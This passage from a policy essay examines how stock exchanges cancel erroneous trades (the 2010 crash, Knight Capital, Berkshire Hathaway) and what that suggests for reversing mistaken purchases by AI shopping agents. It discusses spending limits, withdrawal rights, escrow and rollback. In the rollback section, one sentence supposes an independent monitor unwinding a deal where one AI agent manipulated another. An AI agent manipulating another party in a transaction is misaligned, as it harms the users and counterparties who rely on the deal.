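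If several exchanges rule together on a large number of trades, their decision is immediately final and cannot be appealed, because traders need to know quickly which shares they own.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many American share prices collapsed for a few minutes and then recovered. Shares in the brewer Boston Beer fell from $56 to as low as 1 cent and closed at $55.82, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010). The newspaper observed that computers were trading as instructed at prices where no human would have wanted them to.

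The exchanges cancelled every trade made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. at a price at least 60% above or below the last price at or before 2.40. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, understood that this affected 286 securities. If a stock had been trading at $56, the exchanges would have cancelled sales at $22.40 or less. An investor whose shares had sold for $22 would have got them back, but one whose shares had sold for $23 would have lost $33 a share because the sale stood.

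Any fixed threshold treats similar cases differently when they fall just on either side of it. Worse, nobody could have known beforehand what threshold the exchanges would use. Their rules already contained thresholds of 3% to 10% but let them choose a higher figure, and they settled on 60% after the crash. In its order approving a reform that September, the SEC (2010) wrote that the process "was not sufficiently clear or transparent to market participants". BATS, one of the exchanges, said that announcing which trades would be cancelled took so long because the exchanges had to agree on a percentage.

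The reform took away most of this discretion. Exchanges now had to cancel trades priced 30% or more away from the reference price when an event involved 20 or more stocks, and 10% or more away when it involved between 5 and 19. They could consider other factors only in smaller events. They could still cancel trades after a computer malfunction, but the new text made clear that the malfunction had to be in the exchange's own systems, not a trading firm's.

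Some firms argued that the exchanges should correct the price of an erroneous trade instead of cancelling it, because they worried about traders who had already acted on the trade before the exchange undid it. Suppose a trader had bought the $56 stock for $20 during the crash and sold it moments later for $25. Under the 60% cut-off, the exchange would cancel the purchase but let the sale stand. The trader would then owe shares they no longer had and would have to buy them for about $56, losing about $31 a share. If the exchange had instead raised the purchase price to $22.40, both trades would have stood and the trader would have made $2.60 a share.

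Another commenter pointed out that someone who wanted to prevent cancellations could exploit the thresholds by causing an erroneous trade in one more stock, so that the 30% threshold applied instead of the 10% one. The SEC approved the reform anyway, as a "productive first step".

### Price bands

Several commenters in 2010 said it would be better to prevent bad trades. The exchanges did this with limit up-limit down, a system the SEC approved as a trial in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. It sets a highest and lowest permitted price for each stock throughout the day and blocks trades outside that range.

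The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains how the price bands are calculated. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The bands are 5% above and below it for large companies and certain funds, and 10% for most other stocks, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 has bands at $23.75 and $26.25. For large companies, the percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

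If the highest bid reaches the upper band, or the lowest asking price falls to the lower one, the market has 15 seconds to clear the order. If it doesn't, trading in the stock stops for five minutes so that people can work out whether the price is right. In 2025 stocks entered this 15-second period 97,195 times and paused 10,763 times, so most of these episodes ended within seconds.

The bands made most cancellations during regular hours seem unnecessary, and in 2022 the exchanges changed their rules so that trades inside the bands generally stand. In a filing that appears in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE National, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), NYSE National, a sister exchange of NYSE, argued that traders needed certainty and that preventing an erroneous trade protected them better than cancelling it later. Exchanges still review trades if the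 bands were unavailable, if an exchange fault let a trade through outside them, or if the stock isn't covered by them. They can also intervene when the reference price was wrong, for example after a stock split.

As a result, the thresholds in the table matter mainly outside regular hours, when trading is about to grow. NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other exchanges were due to begin overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading, until now on private venues, made up only 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026. With so few buyers and sellers, a single bad order can move a price a long way.

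The overnight bands are wider and simpler. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), exchanges set them from the day's official closing price and the last sale as of 7.45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the smaller of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the larger. A stock that closed at $40 and last sold for $42 by 7.45 p.m. can trade overnight between $32 and $50.40. Trading doesn't pause automatically when the price hits a band. Exchanges will still be able to cancel trades afterwards. PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours* reports that Arca will review overnight trades on the same basis as those in its early and late sessions.

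### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

Knight used a program called SMARS to take each customer's order, split it into smaller ones and send those to the exchanges. The program contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

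In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new NYSE scheme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the order setting that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody noticed. On the missed server, the setting still activated Power Peg.

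Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9.30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth sent a stream of orders to the exchanges for every customer order it received, no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this on to SMARS. Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading, and made it worse when they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

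In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, including many shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

The unwanted shares went into an internal account and exceeded its $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, although the screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The $2 million limit was therefore much like a $600 cap that a user types into a chat and no software checks.

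### Why only six stocks qualified

NYSE reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. In a notice relayed by NPR, the exchange cancelled trades in those six stocks made between 9.30 and 10.15 at prices 30% or more away from that day's opening price. The 30% threshold applied because the event involved more than 20 stocks.

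One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares rose from $3.50 at the previous close to $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) gives the cut-off for cancelling trades as $4.68, 30% above $3.60. Sellers who got $14 a share from Knight had to take their shares back, but those who got $4.67 kept the money.

In nearly all the other stocks, Knight's trades moved prices by much less than 30%. Even in the 37 stocks where Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, few trades can have reached that threshold. Knight's losses averaged about $1.16 a share, or $115 a trade. Any one of these trades would have looked normal to an exchange officer, and the rule had no threshold for the number of trades, which was the actual error.

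Knight also had less protection because its error was so widespread. If the same fault had affected only four stocks, the exchange would have used the thresholds for single stocks, which start at 3%. The threshold was higher for widespread errors because cancelling trades across 150 stocks would have left thousands of other traders with shares they thought they had sold, or without shares they thought they had bought.

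Knight also couldn't ask for a special exception, because the 2010 reform had ended the exchanges' power to choose a threshold after the event and the malfunction was in Knight's own software. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, later said that "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, disagreed, arguing that there was no reason to put a whole firm at risk because "some knucklehead or series of knuckleheads" had made a big mistake (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*, 2012).

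Joyce has a point about the traders who profited. If an investor sold a $10 share to Knight for $10.50, cancelling the sale would have taken away a 50-cent windfall, which isn't quite the same as making the investor pay for Knight's error. But many of Knight's counterparties would already have used the money or shares in further trades, as B2C2 did with its bitcoin in the Singapore case, so cancelling could have caused them real losses. They had also traded at believable prices, and only Knight could have prevented the mistake. On balance, the exchanges were right to let the trades stand.

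The SEC's order says that Knight's trades moved prices, so that some other investors got better prices than they otherwise would have and some got worse ones, but it doesn't identify who gained. Investors who sold to Knight while it was pushing a price up gained. Anyone else who bought the same stock then paid too much, and the exchange didn't correct that either unless the trade passed the 30% threshold.

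### Who paid for Knight's error

The trades in the extra shares were Knight's, so the firm and its owners bore the losses. The customers behind the 212 orders didn't pay for those shares. A group of financial firms led by Jefferies rescued Knight with new money, and existing shareholders lost 70% of their equity. In July 2013 Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

Knight bore the loss its own software caused, whereas the loss from an AI agent's mistake usually falls on the user. If a customer asked Knight for 100 shares and its software bought 100,000, Knight had to keep the other 99,900. If a user asks an agent for one hotel room and it books two, the user pays for both, and the agent's provider loses nothing unless someone makes a successful claim against it.

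Some experts thought Knight shouldn't take all the blame. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that NYSE had made 35 changes to its trading rules by early August that year and that the SEC had approved the new scheme for small investors only a month before it started. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, said that exchanges usually test a new system on a few stocks first. NYSE replied that it had published the details the previous October, that Knight had successfully tested the system, and that it had told firms to begin with a few stocks. The timetable is a weak excuse, because Knight's competitors faced the same one and don't seem to have had similar problems.

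### The market access rule

Two years before Knight's loss, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires every broker that can send orders directly to an exchange to have automatic checks that stop certain orders before they are sent.

The broker must set a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and block any order that would exceed it. It must also block orders whose price or size is clearly mistaken, and orders that appear to be duplicates. It has to test these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The broker is responsible, including to the exchange, for orders a customer places under its name, even if the customer or the customer's computer made all the decisions.

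In October 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle SEC charges that it had broken this rule, the first case the SEC had brought under it (SEC 2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The penalty was for the missing safeguards, not for making a mistake. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but none just before SMARS sent its orders to the exchanges. Comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have revealed the problem. Knight also had no firm-wide limit that could stop trading automatically, and no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. The settlement also covered related violations, including selling shares that Knight hadn't arranged to borrow.

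The SEC also criticised Knight for learning too little from an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of its trading desks had used test data by mistake when the market opened, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost in the market. The prospect of that fine probably would not have made much difference to a firm that already stood to lose $460 million. But the rule specified exactly what precautions a careful firm takes. Knight had plenty of reason to avoid such a loss, yet its compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they were good enough.

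### Goldman Sachs in 2013

A year after Knight's error, the investment bank Goldman Sachs made a similar one and got most of its money back. On 20 August 2013 a faulty software setting turned thousands of its provisional orders for options into real ones and gave each a price of $1. (An option is a right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price.) Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the exchanges before the market opened, and many went through within minutes.

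The options exchanges cancelled many of the trades and adjusted the prices of others. In 2015, the SEC fined Goldman $7 million under the market access rule. It put the bank's loss at $38 million and said the loss could have been as much as $500 million.

Goldman and Knight had both sent orders by mistake, and both lacked adequate checks. Goldman fared better because its software got the price wrong, not because it was more careful or more deserving of help. A price of $1 for an option worth many times that is an obvious error. Options exchanges could also adjust prices, as some commenters had wanted for shares in 2010, so a trader on the other side could keep the option and pay a price closer to its real value.

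The difference matters for AI agents because most of their mistakes resemble Knight's. The agent that bought 72 unwanted eggs presumably paid the normal price. An agent that books the same hotel room twice pays the usual rate both times. A rule based only on price would cancel neither purchase.

### Berkshire Hathaway at $185 and at $741,971

Sometimes the exchange's own systems are at fault. Fortune (2024) reported that on 3 June 2024, a new version of the software that distributes price data may have caused errors in the price bands. At about 9.50 a.m. the recorded price of a Class A share in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, fell from about $622,000 to $185, and NYSE halted trading.

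The exchange later cancelled all trades made between 9.50 and 9.51 at or below $603,718.30, with no right of appeal, according to the broadcaster KION. That figure is exactly 3% below $622,390, so the exchange seems to have applied the usual threshold for a stock above $50. Anyone who had bought a share for $185 got their money back.

The next error was harder to fix. During the halt, many small investors saw the $185 price and placed market orders, which buy at whatever price is available. When trading resumed at 11.35, the price was $648,000, and it rose to $741,971 in 98 seconds. Some of these investors bought at that peak price. The stock closed that day at $631,110.

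Interactive Brokers, whose customers had placed some of the orders, asked the exchanges to cancel the trades, and the exchanges refused. Under the 2022 rules, they could not review trades inside the price bands, and all of these trades were inside them. The bands for this stock were 10% wide and based on the average of recent prices, so they rose as the price rose. Milan Galik, the broker's chief executive, complained to the SEC in a letter, *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024). He pointed out that under the older 3% threshold, even the opening trade at $648,000 would have been far enough from $622,000 to qualify for review.

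Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' trades and lost about $48 million, according to its *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024). NYSE rejected its entire claim for compensation, although Galik's letter says the exchange and its data affiliate compensated some other firms.

Galik wants the exchanges to have discretion again, at least in extraordinary circumstances and perhaps only if most of them agree. The case for it is strong here because an exchange fault had started the trouble, and NYSE didn't cancel the $185 trades until nearly 4 p.m., so the false price was still displayed when investors placed their orders. But discretion caused the confusion of May 2010. An exchange that can choose which trades to cancel can also favour itself, particularly when its own systems are to blame.

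The investors could also have easily protected themselves by setting a price limit. An order to buy at no more than $200 would never have gone through. Leaving out the limit was the same mistake as telling an agent to book a hotel without mentioning a price.

An exchange that isn't bound by these rules may refuse to cancel any trades. On 21 November 2026, bitcoin briefly sold for C$24,250 (about US$16,900) on the Canadian-dollar market of Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange. Cole (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades*, puts this 71% below bitcoin's US-dollar price. Kraken said its platform had processed the orders correctly, and let the trades stand. An American stock exchange would probably have paused trading long before the price fell that far.

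### What would carry over to a hotel booking

The exchanges' test depends on a public reference price. Identical shares of Berkshire or Boston Beer have the same value at the same moment, and everybody can see the last sale. Hotel room prices, by contrast, differ between websites, change with the cancellation terms, and can triple during a conference. An officer who looked up the $1,900 room would find that the hotel was asking $1,900 for it, and would let the booking stand.

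Public prices would help with only a smaller group of mistakes. If an agent paid $19,000 for a room that the hotel normally sells for $190, anyone could see the error without knowing what the user wanted. The same is true of groceries and electronics that many shops sell. A provider or card network could compare the price of such goods with other sellers' prices and question any purchase that was, say, 50% more expensive.

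In the hotel example, the useful reference price is the user's own limit. It is as easy to apply as the last sale price of a share, and $1,900 is more than three times the $600 limit. Unlike a stock price, the user's limit is private, so it can serve as a reference price only if the user records it before the purchase in a form that the other side can check, such as a signed mandate. No such figure exists for a poor in-scope purchase, such as the non-refundable room at $590, and the exchanges offer no guidance on handling one.

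The parties to a stock trade also differ from the parties to a hotel booking. Every member of a stock exchange has agreed in advance to its cancellation rule, and Quoine lost in Singapore because it had no such rule. Members both buy and sell throughout the day, so a firm that loses from one cancellation may gain from the next. A hotel is always the seller, so it would bear the cost of every cancelled booking and never benefit from one. That gives it good reason to refuse agents' orders or charge more for them.

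Members also have staff and software to watch for errors, so a 30-minute deadline is reasonable for them. A user who has handed over a task to save time may not read the confirmation e-mail until the next day. But small investors don't watch the market all day either. Their brokers do it for them and file the request. Similarly, an AI provider's software could check each booking against the user's instruction within seconds and ask the hotel to cancel if the two don't match.

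Cancelling a sale costs the seller little when the goods are interchangeable. A seller who gets back 1,000 ordinary shares can usually sell them again within seconds at about the market price. A hotel can do nearly the same with a room, but only if the booking is cancelled early enough, and a plumber can't take back a finished repair. Even with shares, cancellation becomes costly once the other side has traded again, which is why the exchanges keep their deadlines so short.

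The check before the order is the easiest part to apply to AI agents' purchases, because it doesn't depend on any of these conditions. Rule 15c3-5 requires the firm that sends the order to compare it with a limit set in advance, and to block it if it is too large or appears to be a duplicate, whether or not the shares are interchangeable or the price is fair. A provider could apply the same checks to a hotel room, a flight or a box of eggs. When the seller can't take something back and resell it, blocking the order is also the only way to avoid the loss altogether.

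## A right to reverse agent payments

Checks before payment will miss some mistakes, and a user who notices one quickly may want to cancel the purchase. American law gives users no general right to cancel, and the EU's right to cancel excludes most hotel bookings. Lawmakers, card networks or marketplaces could create a wider right, but it would have to be fair to the merchant.

### What a reversal rule has to settle

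Whoever writes the rule must decide whether users can reverse a payment after any change of mind or only after a provable error, such as a price above the recorded limit. The rule must also specify who can request a reversal, since the provider's software could file a request sooner than most users would. The deadline could run from the purchase, the delivery or the moment the user learns of the mistake.

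Someone has to decide disputed requests for reversal. The hotel has a reason to refuse them, and the user's bank has a reason to grant them if it can pass the loss on, so a neutral body or an automatic test would be better than either. The rule must also specify what each side returns. The user in the hotel example can give back the whole room, but someone who has eaten half of an unwanted box of eggs can return only the rest. Somebody must also cover the merchant's losses, such as a booking site's commission or the income from a guest the hotel turned away.

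### When a reversal is worthwhile

A reversal is worthwhile if it saves the payer more than it costs everyone else:

payer's avoided loss > merchant's reliance cost + handling cost + cost of less certain sales

The reliance cost is how much worse off the merchant is than if the mistaken order had never arrived. It excludes the profit on that order, which the merchant would not have made without the mistake. The last cost comes from merchants' need to plan around their orders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the systems agents will need around them, notes that online merchants may struggle to predict demand if customers undo orders at highly variable rates. If this uncertainty costs a hotel $2 a booking and customers reverse one booking in 50, it adds $100 to the cost of each reversal.

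Suppose, using invented figures, that the stay in the hotel example begins ten days after the booking. The user values the room at $600, so paying $1,900 leaves them $1,300 worse off. Without the mistaken booking, the hotel would have expected to earn $1,700 from other guests, allowing for the chance that the room stayed empty. If the user cancels three days before arrival, the hotel expects to earn only $800 from other guests. Handling costs $30.

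| When the user cancels | User's avoided loss | Hotel's reliance cost | Handling and less certain sales | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour after booking | $1,300 | $0 | $130 | $1,170 gain |
| One week after booking | $1,300 | $900 | $130 | $270 gain |
| After the stay | $1,300 | $1,700 | $130 | $530 loss |

An hour after the booking, the case for cancelling is overwhelming. After a week, it depends on the hotel's chances of finding another guest. If the hotel expected to earn less than $530 from another guest, cancelling would do more harm than good. If the stay were two months away, a week's delay would cost the hotel almost nothing, so a sensible deadline would depend on the arrival date as well as the booking date. After the stay, the user has nothing to hand back, and a claim for $1,300 against the provider makes more sense.

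The test doesn't determine who should pay the costs. After a week, a full refund would cost the hotel $900 or more for somebody else's mistake. If the user paid the hotel's costs instead, they would still be better off cancelling. They would also have no reason to cancel when the costs exceeded the benefit, so nobody else would need to estimate what the room was worth to them. If the agent broke a recorded limit, the provider should then reimburse the user.

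### The EU's 14-day right to withdraw

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (EUR-Lex, 2022) lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The period starts on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services. If the seller doesn't tell the consumer about the right, the period can last up to 12 months longer. The consumer's notice ends the contract without anyone's approval.

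The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of the notice, but can wait until it receives the goods or proof that the consumer has sent them. The consumer normally pays the return postage and any loss of value from handling the goods more than necessary to test them. If an agent buys the wrong shoes for €120 and the return postage is €8, the user loses €8. The right applies whatever the user asked for, so it also covers poor purchases that were within the user's instruction, which are the hardest to resolve by examining that instruction.

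Most of the exclusions cover purchases that a seller would struggle to resell, such as made-to-order goods, food that spoils quickly, and hotel rooms, hire cars and leisure services for specific dates. The $1,900 room is excluded even one hour after booking, when cancelling would cost the hotel almost nothing. A shorter right for such bookings would fit the hotel's actual costs better than no right.

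Since 19 June 2026, online sellers have had to display a withdrawal button, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The consumer presses it, identifies the contract and confirms, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Consumer Protection Law Update*, and the seller must promptly acknowledge the withdrawal. The button doesn't extend the right of withdrawal to any additional types of purchase, but its standard wording should make it easy for an agent to find. An agent that noticed it had bought something by mistake could probably withdraw from the purchase within seconds.

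Not everyone accepts that buyers should have such a right. Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?*, points out that it significantly weakens the principle that people must keep their promises, and so needs justification. Posner and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, offer an economic justification. They argue that buyers learn about goods by having them, but the goods lose value in the meantime, so the right is worth having when the learning is worth more than the lost value. They consider it plausible at least as a default rule, and note that many American merchants offer returns without being legally required to. The argument seems stronger for agents' purchases, because a user who has never seen the product page has more to learn when the parcel arrives.

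Voluntary return policies may not be enough if buyers are too trusting. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* presents a model in which buyers believe a seller's exaggerated claims, underestimate how likely they are to cancel, and accept terms that are too strict. A compulsory minimum right to cancel helps these buyers. Someone who believes the advertising for an AI agent could see little risk in letting the agent book non-refundable rooms.

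### The 24-hour rule for air tickets

A narrower rule applies to airlines in the United States. Under the federal regulation *Customer Service Plan* (eCFR), they must either let customers cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking or hold the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment. The rule covers only bookings made at least a week before departure, which gives the airline several days to resell the seat.

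The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* confirms that an airline can choose whether to hold a reservation without payment or allow free cancellation. An order from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) records that American Airlines had chosen the hold. A hold doesn't help a user whose agent has already paid, so a version of the rule for agents would have to require free cancellation.

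A similar rule would work well in the hotel example. The user booked ten days ahead and could get the $1,900 back by reading the confirmation e-mail that evening and cancelling. Nobody would have to examine the instruction, so the right would also cover the non-refundable room at $590. It would not cover a room booked for the same night.

Airlines also make pricing mistakes, and the U.S. Department of Transportation has dealt with these differently. It used to make airlines honour most fares they had advertised by mistake. In May 2015, its *Enforcement Policy Regarding Mistaken Fares* temporarily allowed them to cancel such tickets if they could prove the mistake. The airline had to refund the fare and reimburse expenses the passenger had incurred because of the ticket, such as a non-refundable hotel room or a visa fee. It did not have to compensate the passenger for losing a bargain.

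The same approach could work when the buyer makes the mistake. The user would have to prove that the agent had exceeded the cap, and the hotel would recover its actual costs but not its expected profit. Unlike a free 24-hour right, this would require evidence, but it would protect the hotel much better when the user complains late.

### Citibank and the Revlon loan

American courts can already reverse some mistaken payments through restitution. Someone who mistakenly pays a person who isn't entitled to the money can generally claim it back, unless the recipient has relied on the payment so heavily that repaying it would be unjust. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these principles to one of the largest payment errors on record.

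In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and divert the principal to an internal account. The diversion required three settings, but an employee entered only one, and two others approved the payment because they shared the misunderstanding. A warning appeared that money would leave the bank, but it didn't give the amount. Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, three years before the loan was due.

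Citibank found the error the next morning and began asking for the money back that afternoon. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so the mistaken payment had got them out of a bad investment.

In 2021 a trial court let the lenders keep the money under a New York exception for creditors, which lets a lender keep a mistaken repayment of a debt if it didn't know about the mistake. The appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022 because the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment and because a careful investor would have been suspicious enough to call Citibank. The lenders had received no notice of an early repayment, and Revlon was in no position to make one. Kelley Drye's *What Inquiring Minds Should Have Known*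 quotes the court's observation that returning the money would leave the lenders "exactly where they contracted to be".

Restitution should help a user whose agent pays the same hotel bill twice, because the hotel was entitled to only one payment. A hotel that innocently relied on the second payment may be able to keep part of it. *In re: Citibank* (Park, 2022), a separate opinion in the Revlon case, explains that reliance can block repayment only to the extent that it was justified.

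The $1,900 room is a harder case. If the user has a valid contract with the hotel, the hotel is entitled to the money, so the user has no claim to restitution. If the agent lacked authority and there is no contract, the user could claim the $1,900, though the hotel might keep enough to cover what it lost by turning other guests away. Citibank litigated for two years before it won its appeal, while court orders froze the money, and no user could sensibly do the same over one hotel booking.

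### Cancelling because the price fell

A free right to cancel lets people back out of a purchase whenever the price falls, even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose an agent correctly books a room at $600 and the price drops to $450 the next day. The user can book again at the lower price, cancel the first booking and save $150. If the price had risen to $750, the user would have kept the original booking, so the hotel loses when prices fall without gaining when they rise.

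Travellers already do this with air tickets. Going's *24 Hour Cancellation Policy*, a guide from a travel site, advises readers who find a cheaper fare to book it first and then cancel the old ticket within the 24 hours. This takes a person some effort, but an agent could check the price every hour and rebook automatically.

Hotels usually charge more for a refundable rate because the guest can cancel. If every agent booking came with a free right to cancel, a non-refundable rate would become refundable whenever an agent bought it, and hotels would raise their prices for agents or refuse their orders. The EU directive avoids the most extreme version of this problem by excluding goods and services whose prices depend on financial markets.

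Cadsby, Du and colleagues (2015) tested return rights in an auction experiment. When returns were free, many people bid more than the item could possibly be worth, then returned it whatever it turned out to be worth. More generous return terms raised bids and lowered buyers' earnings. The experiment illustrates how buyers can end up paying, through higher prices, for a right that seems free. The effect could be much smaller in an ordinary shop, where buyers don't bid against each other.

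A cancellation fee would reduce the abuse. With a fee of $130, nobody would cancel the $600 room to save $100, while the user with the $1,900 room would still pay it. But a flat fee would make the right useless for a $20 grocery mistake, and no modest fee would deter someone who could save $500. A fee that covers the hotel's actual costs is fairer, though someone has to calculate those costs.

An objective trigger would address the problem more directly by letting the user cancel only if the agent had exceeded the price limit, ignored a required condition or paid twice. A later fall in price would not qualify. The drawback is that the non-refundable room at $590 would not qualify either if the user had never asked for a refundable one.

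Reversing a payment should require reliable evidence of the user's limit, or users could invent one after the price fell. A mandate signed before the purchase prevents this, but users could still abuse it by including a condition that the agent often misses, letting it book anyway, and cancelling only if a better offer appeared. Merchants could protect themselves by reading the mandate and refusing any order that didn't match. But a hotel that sees a $600 limit may raise its price towards $600, as sellers did in bargaining tests when buyers revealed their budgets. It would be better for a payment company to compare the mandate with the order and tell the hotel only whether they match.

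For hotel bookings, the best rule would probably combine these remedies. The user or provider could cancel within 24 hours if the booking broke a recorded limit or duplicated another. A payment company would check the claim against the mandate. The hotel would refund the $1,900 minus its actual costs, and the provider would cover those costs. Users who regret a purchase would have no more right to cancel it than if they had bought it themselves.

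### Payments that nobody can undo

Cancelling a purchase is much easier when a card company can take the money back. After an instant bank transfer, the sender's bank generally can't recover the money unless the recipient or the recipient's bank cooperates. Nobody can erase a confirmed stablecoin transfer from the blockchain.

Coinbase's x402 protocol makes such payments easy for agents. When an agent asks a website for something that costs money, the site replies with a price and payment instructions. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. The site, or a service working for it, checks the signature and sends the payment to the blockchain. The site then delivers the purchase. The exchange can take a few seconds. If the agent has bought the wrong thing, the user depends on the seller to send the money back in a new payment.

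Users keep their legal rights even when a payment is final. Citibank couldn't recall its wire transfers either, but it could sue the recipients because it knew who they were and a court could freeze the money. A user can in principle do the same with a hotel. The user is in a far worse position if the agent has paid an anonymous seller abroad or the recipient has already spent the money.

It often makes sense for very small payments to be final. If an agent pays a tenth of a cent twice for the same data, handling a refund would cost far more than the second payment. But an agent could repeat the mistake thousands of times, so the user needs a limit on total spending. Agents may also use these systems for larger purchases because, as the Consumer Bankers Association warns, they could be cheaper than cards. Saving 2% on a $1,900 room saves the user $38, but the user may lose the only practical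 way to recover the $1,900.

### Delays, escrow, limits and guarantees

One alternative is to delay the payment. The hotel could confirm the room but wait 24 hours before charging the card, and the provider could cancel in the meantime. This also works with stablecoins if the user's wallet waits before sending them. Nobody has to recover any money, but the hotel still has to hold the room for a day. A delay is useful for a stay next month, but not for a room tonight or data the agent needs at once.

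With escrow, a third party holds the money until the seller has done what it promised. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes a version that uses a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. One agent deposits the payment, another performs a computing task and submits a mathematical proof that it did so, and the program checks the proof and releases the money. This protects a buyer from a seller who doesn't deliver, but it wouldn't help with the $1,900 room, because the hotel would deliver what the agent had booked. To prevent that error, the program would also have to compare the booking with the user's limit. This kind of escrow is also harder to use for hotel stays than for computing tasks, because a program can't easily verify whether a room was clean.

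Spending limits prevent the loss instead of reversing it, and they work with any payment method that enforces them. A limit of $600 per payment wouldn't stop an agent from booking two rooms at $590 each, so the user would also need a limit on total spending for the trip.

A guarantor pays the user and lets the merchant keep the money, as American Express plans to do for some agent errors. Only this alternative still helps after the stay, and it works even if nobody can undo the payment. But the guarantor has to recover its costs from somebody, and easy compensation could make users and developers less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the same worry about easy reversals and suggests insurance terms, such as charging the user a premium or a deductible.

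A strict spending limit should come first because it is cheap and prevents the largest errors. A short delay suits expensive purchases that aren't urgent. The guarantor can then cover the remaining losses, including those from mistakes the user discovers too late to cancel.

### Technical rollback

Software developers have long used rollback to return a program to an earlier, working state. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes extending it to agents' actions in the outside world, with a means of undoing an action and a way for people to request a reversal. For example, two users could let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

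Restoring an agent to an earlier state is easier than reversing its payment. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns the agent's working memory and software environment to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping a record of what went wrong so that the agent can try something else. But the hotel's computer is outside that environment. If the agent returns to the moment before it booked the $1,900 room, the hotel still has the booking and the money. If the agent also lost its record of the payment, it might book a second room.

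*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore adds compensating actions, new steps that counteract what the agent has already done. After a mistaken booking, the agent would return to its checkpoint and send the hotel a cancellation. This works only if such an action is available. If the rate is non-refundable and the hotel refuses to cancel, better software can't help, and the user needs a legal or contractual right to reverse the payment.

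Few systems offer even the technical means to reverse an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works provided any form of rollback. Two well-known tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent acted correctly but not whether it could trace and undo a wrong action, so developers can't improve their scores by making mistakes reversible.

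*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions in advance and controlling them more strictly, much as Yao's proposed standard of care would. A shopping agent would therefore check the cancellation terms and payment method before it pays. The agent could book a refundable room by credit card on its own, but would have to ask the user before booking a non-refundable one or paying in stablecoins.

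## How the rule on losses changes what developers and users do

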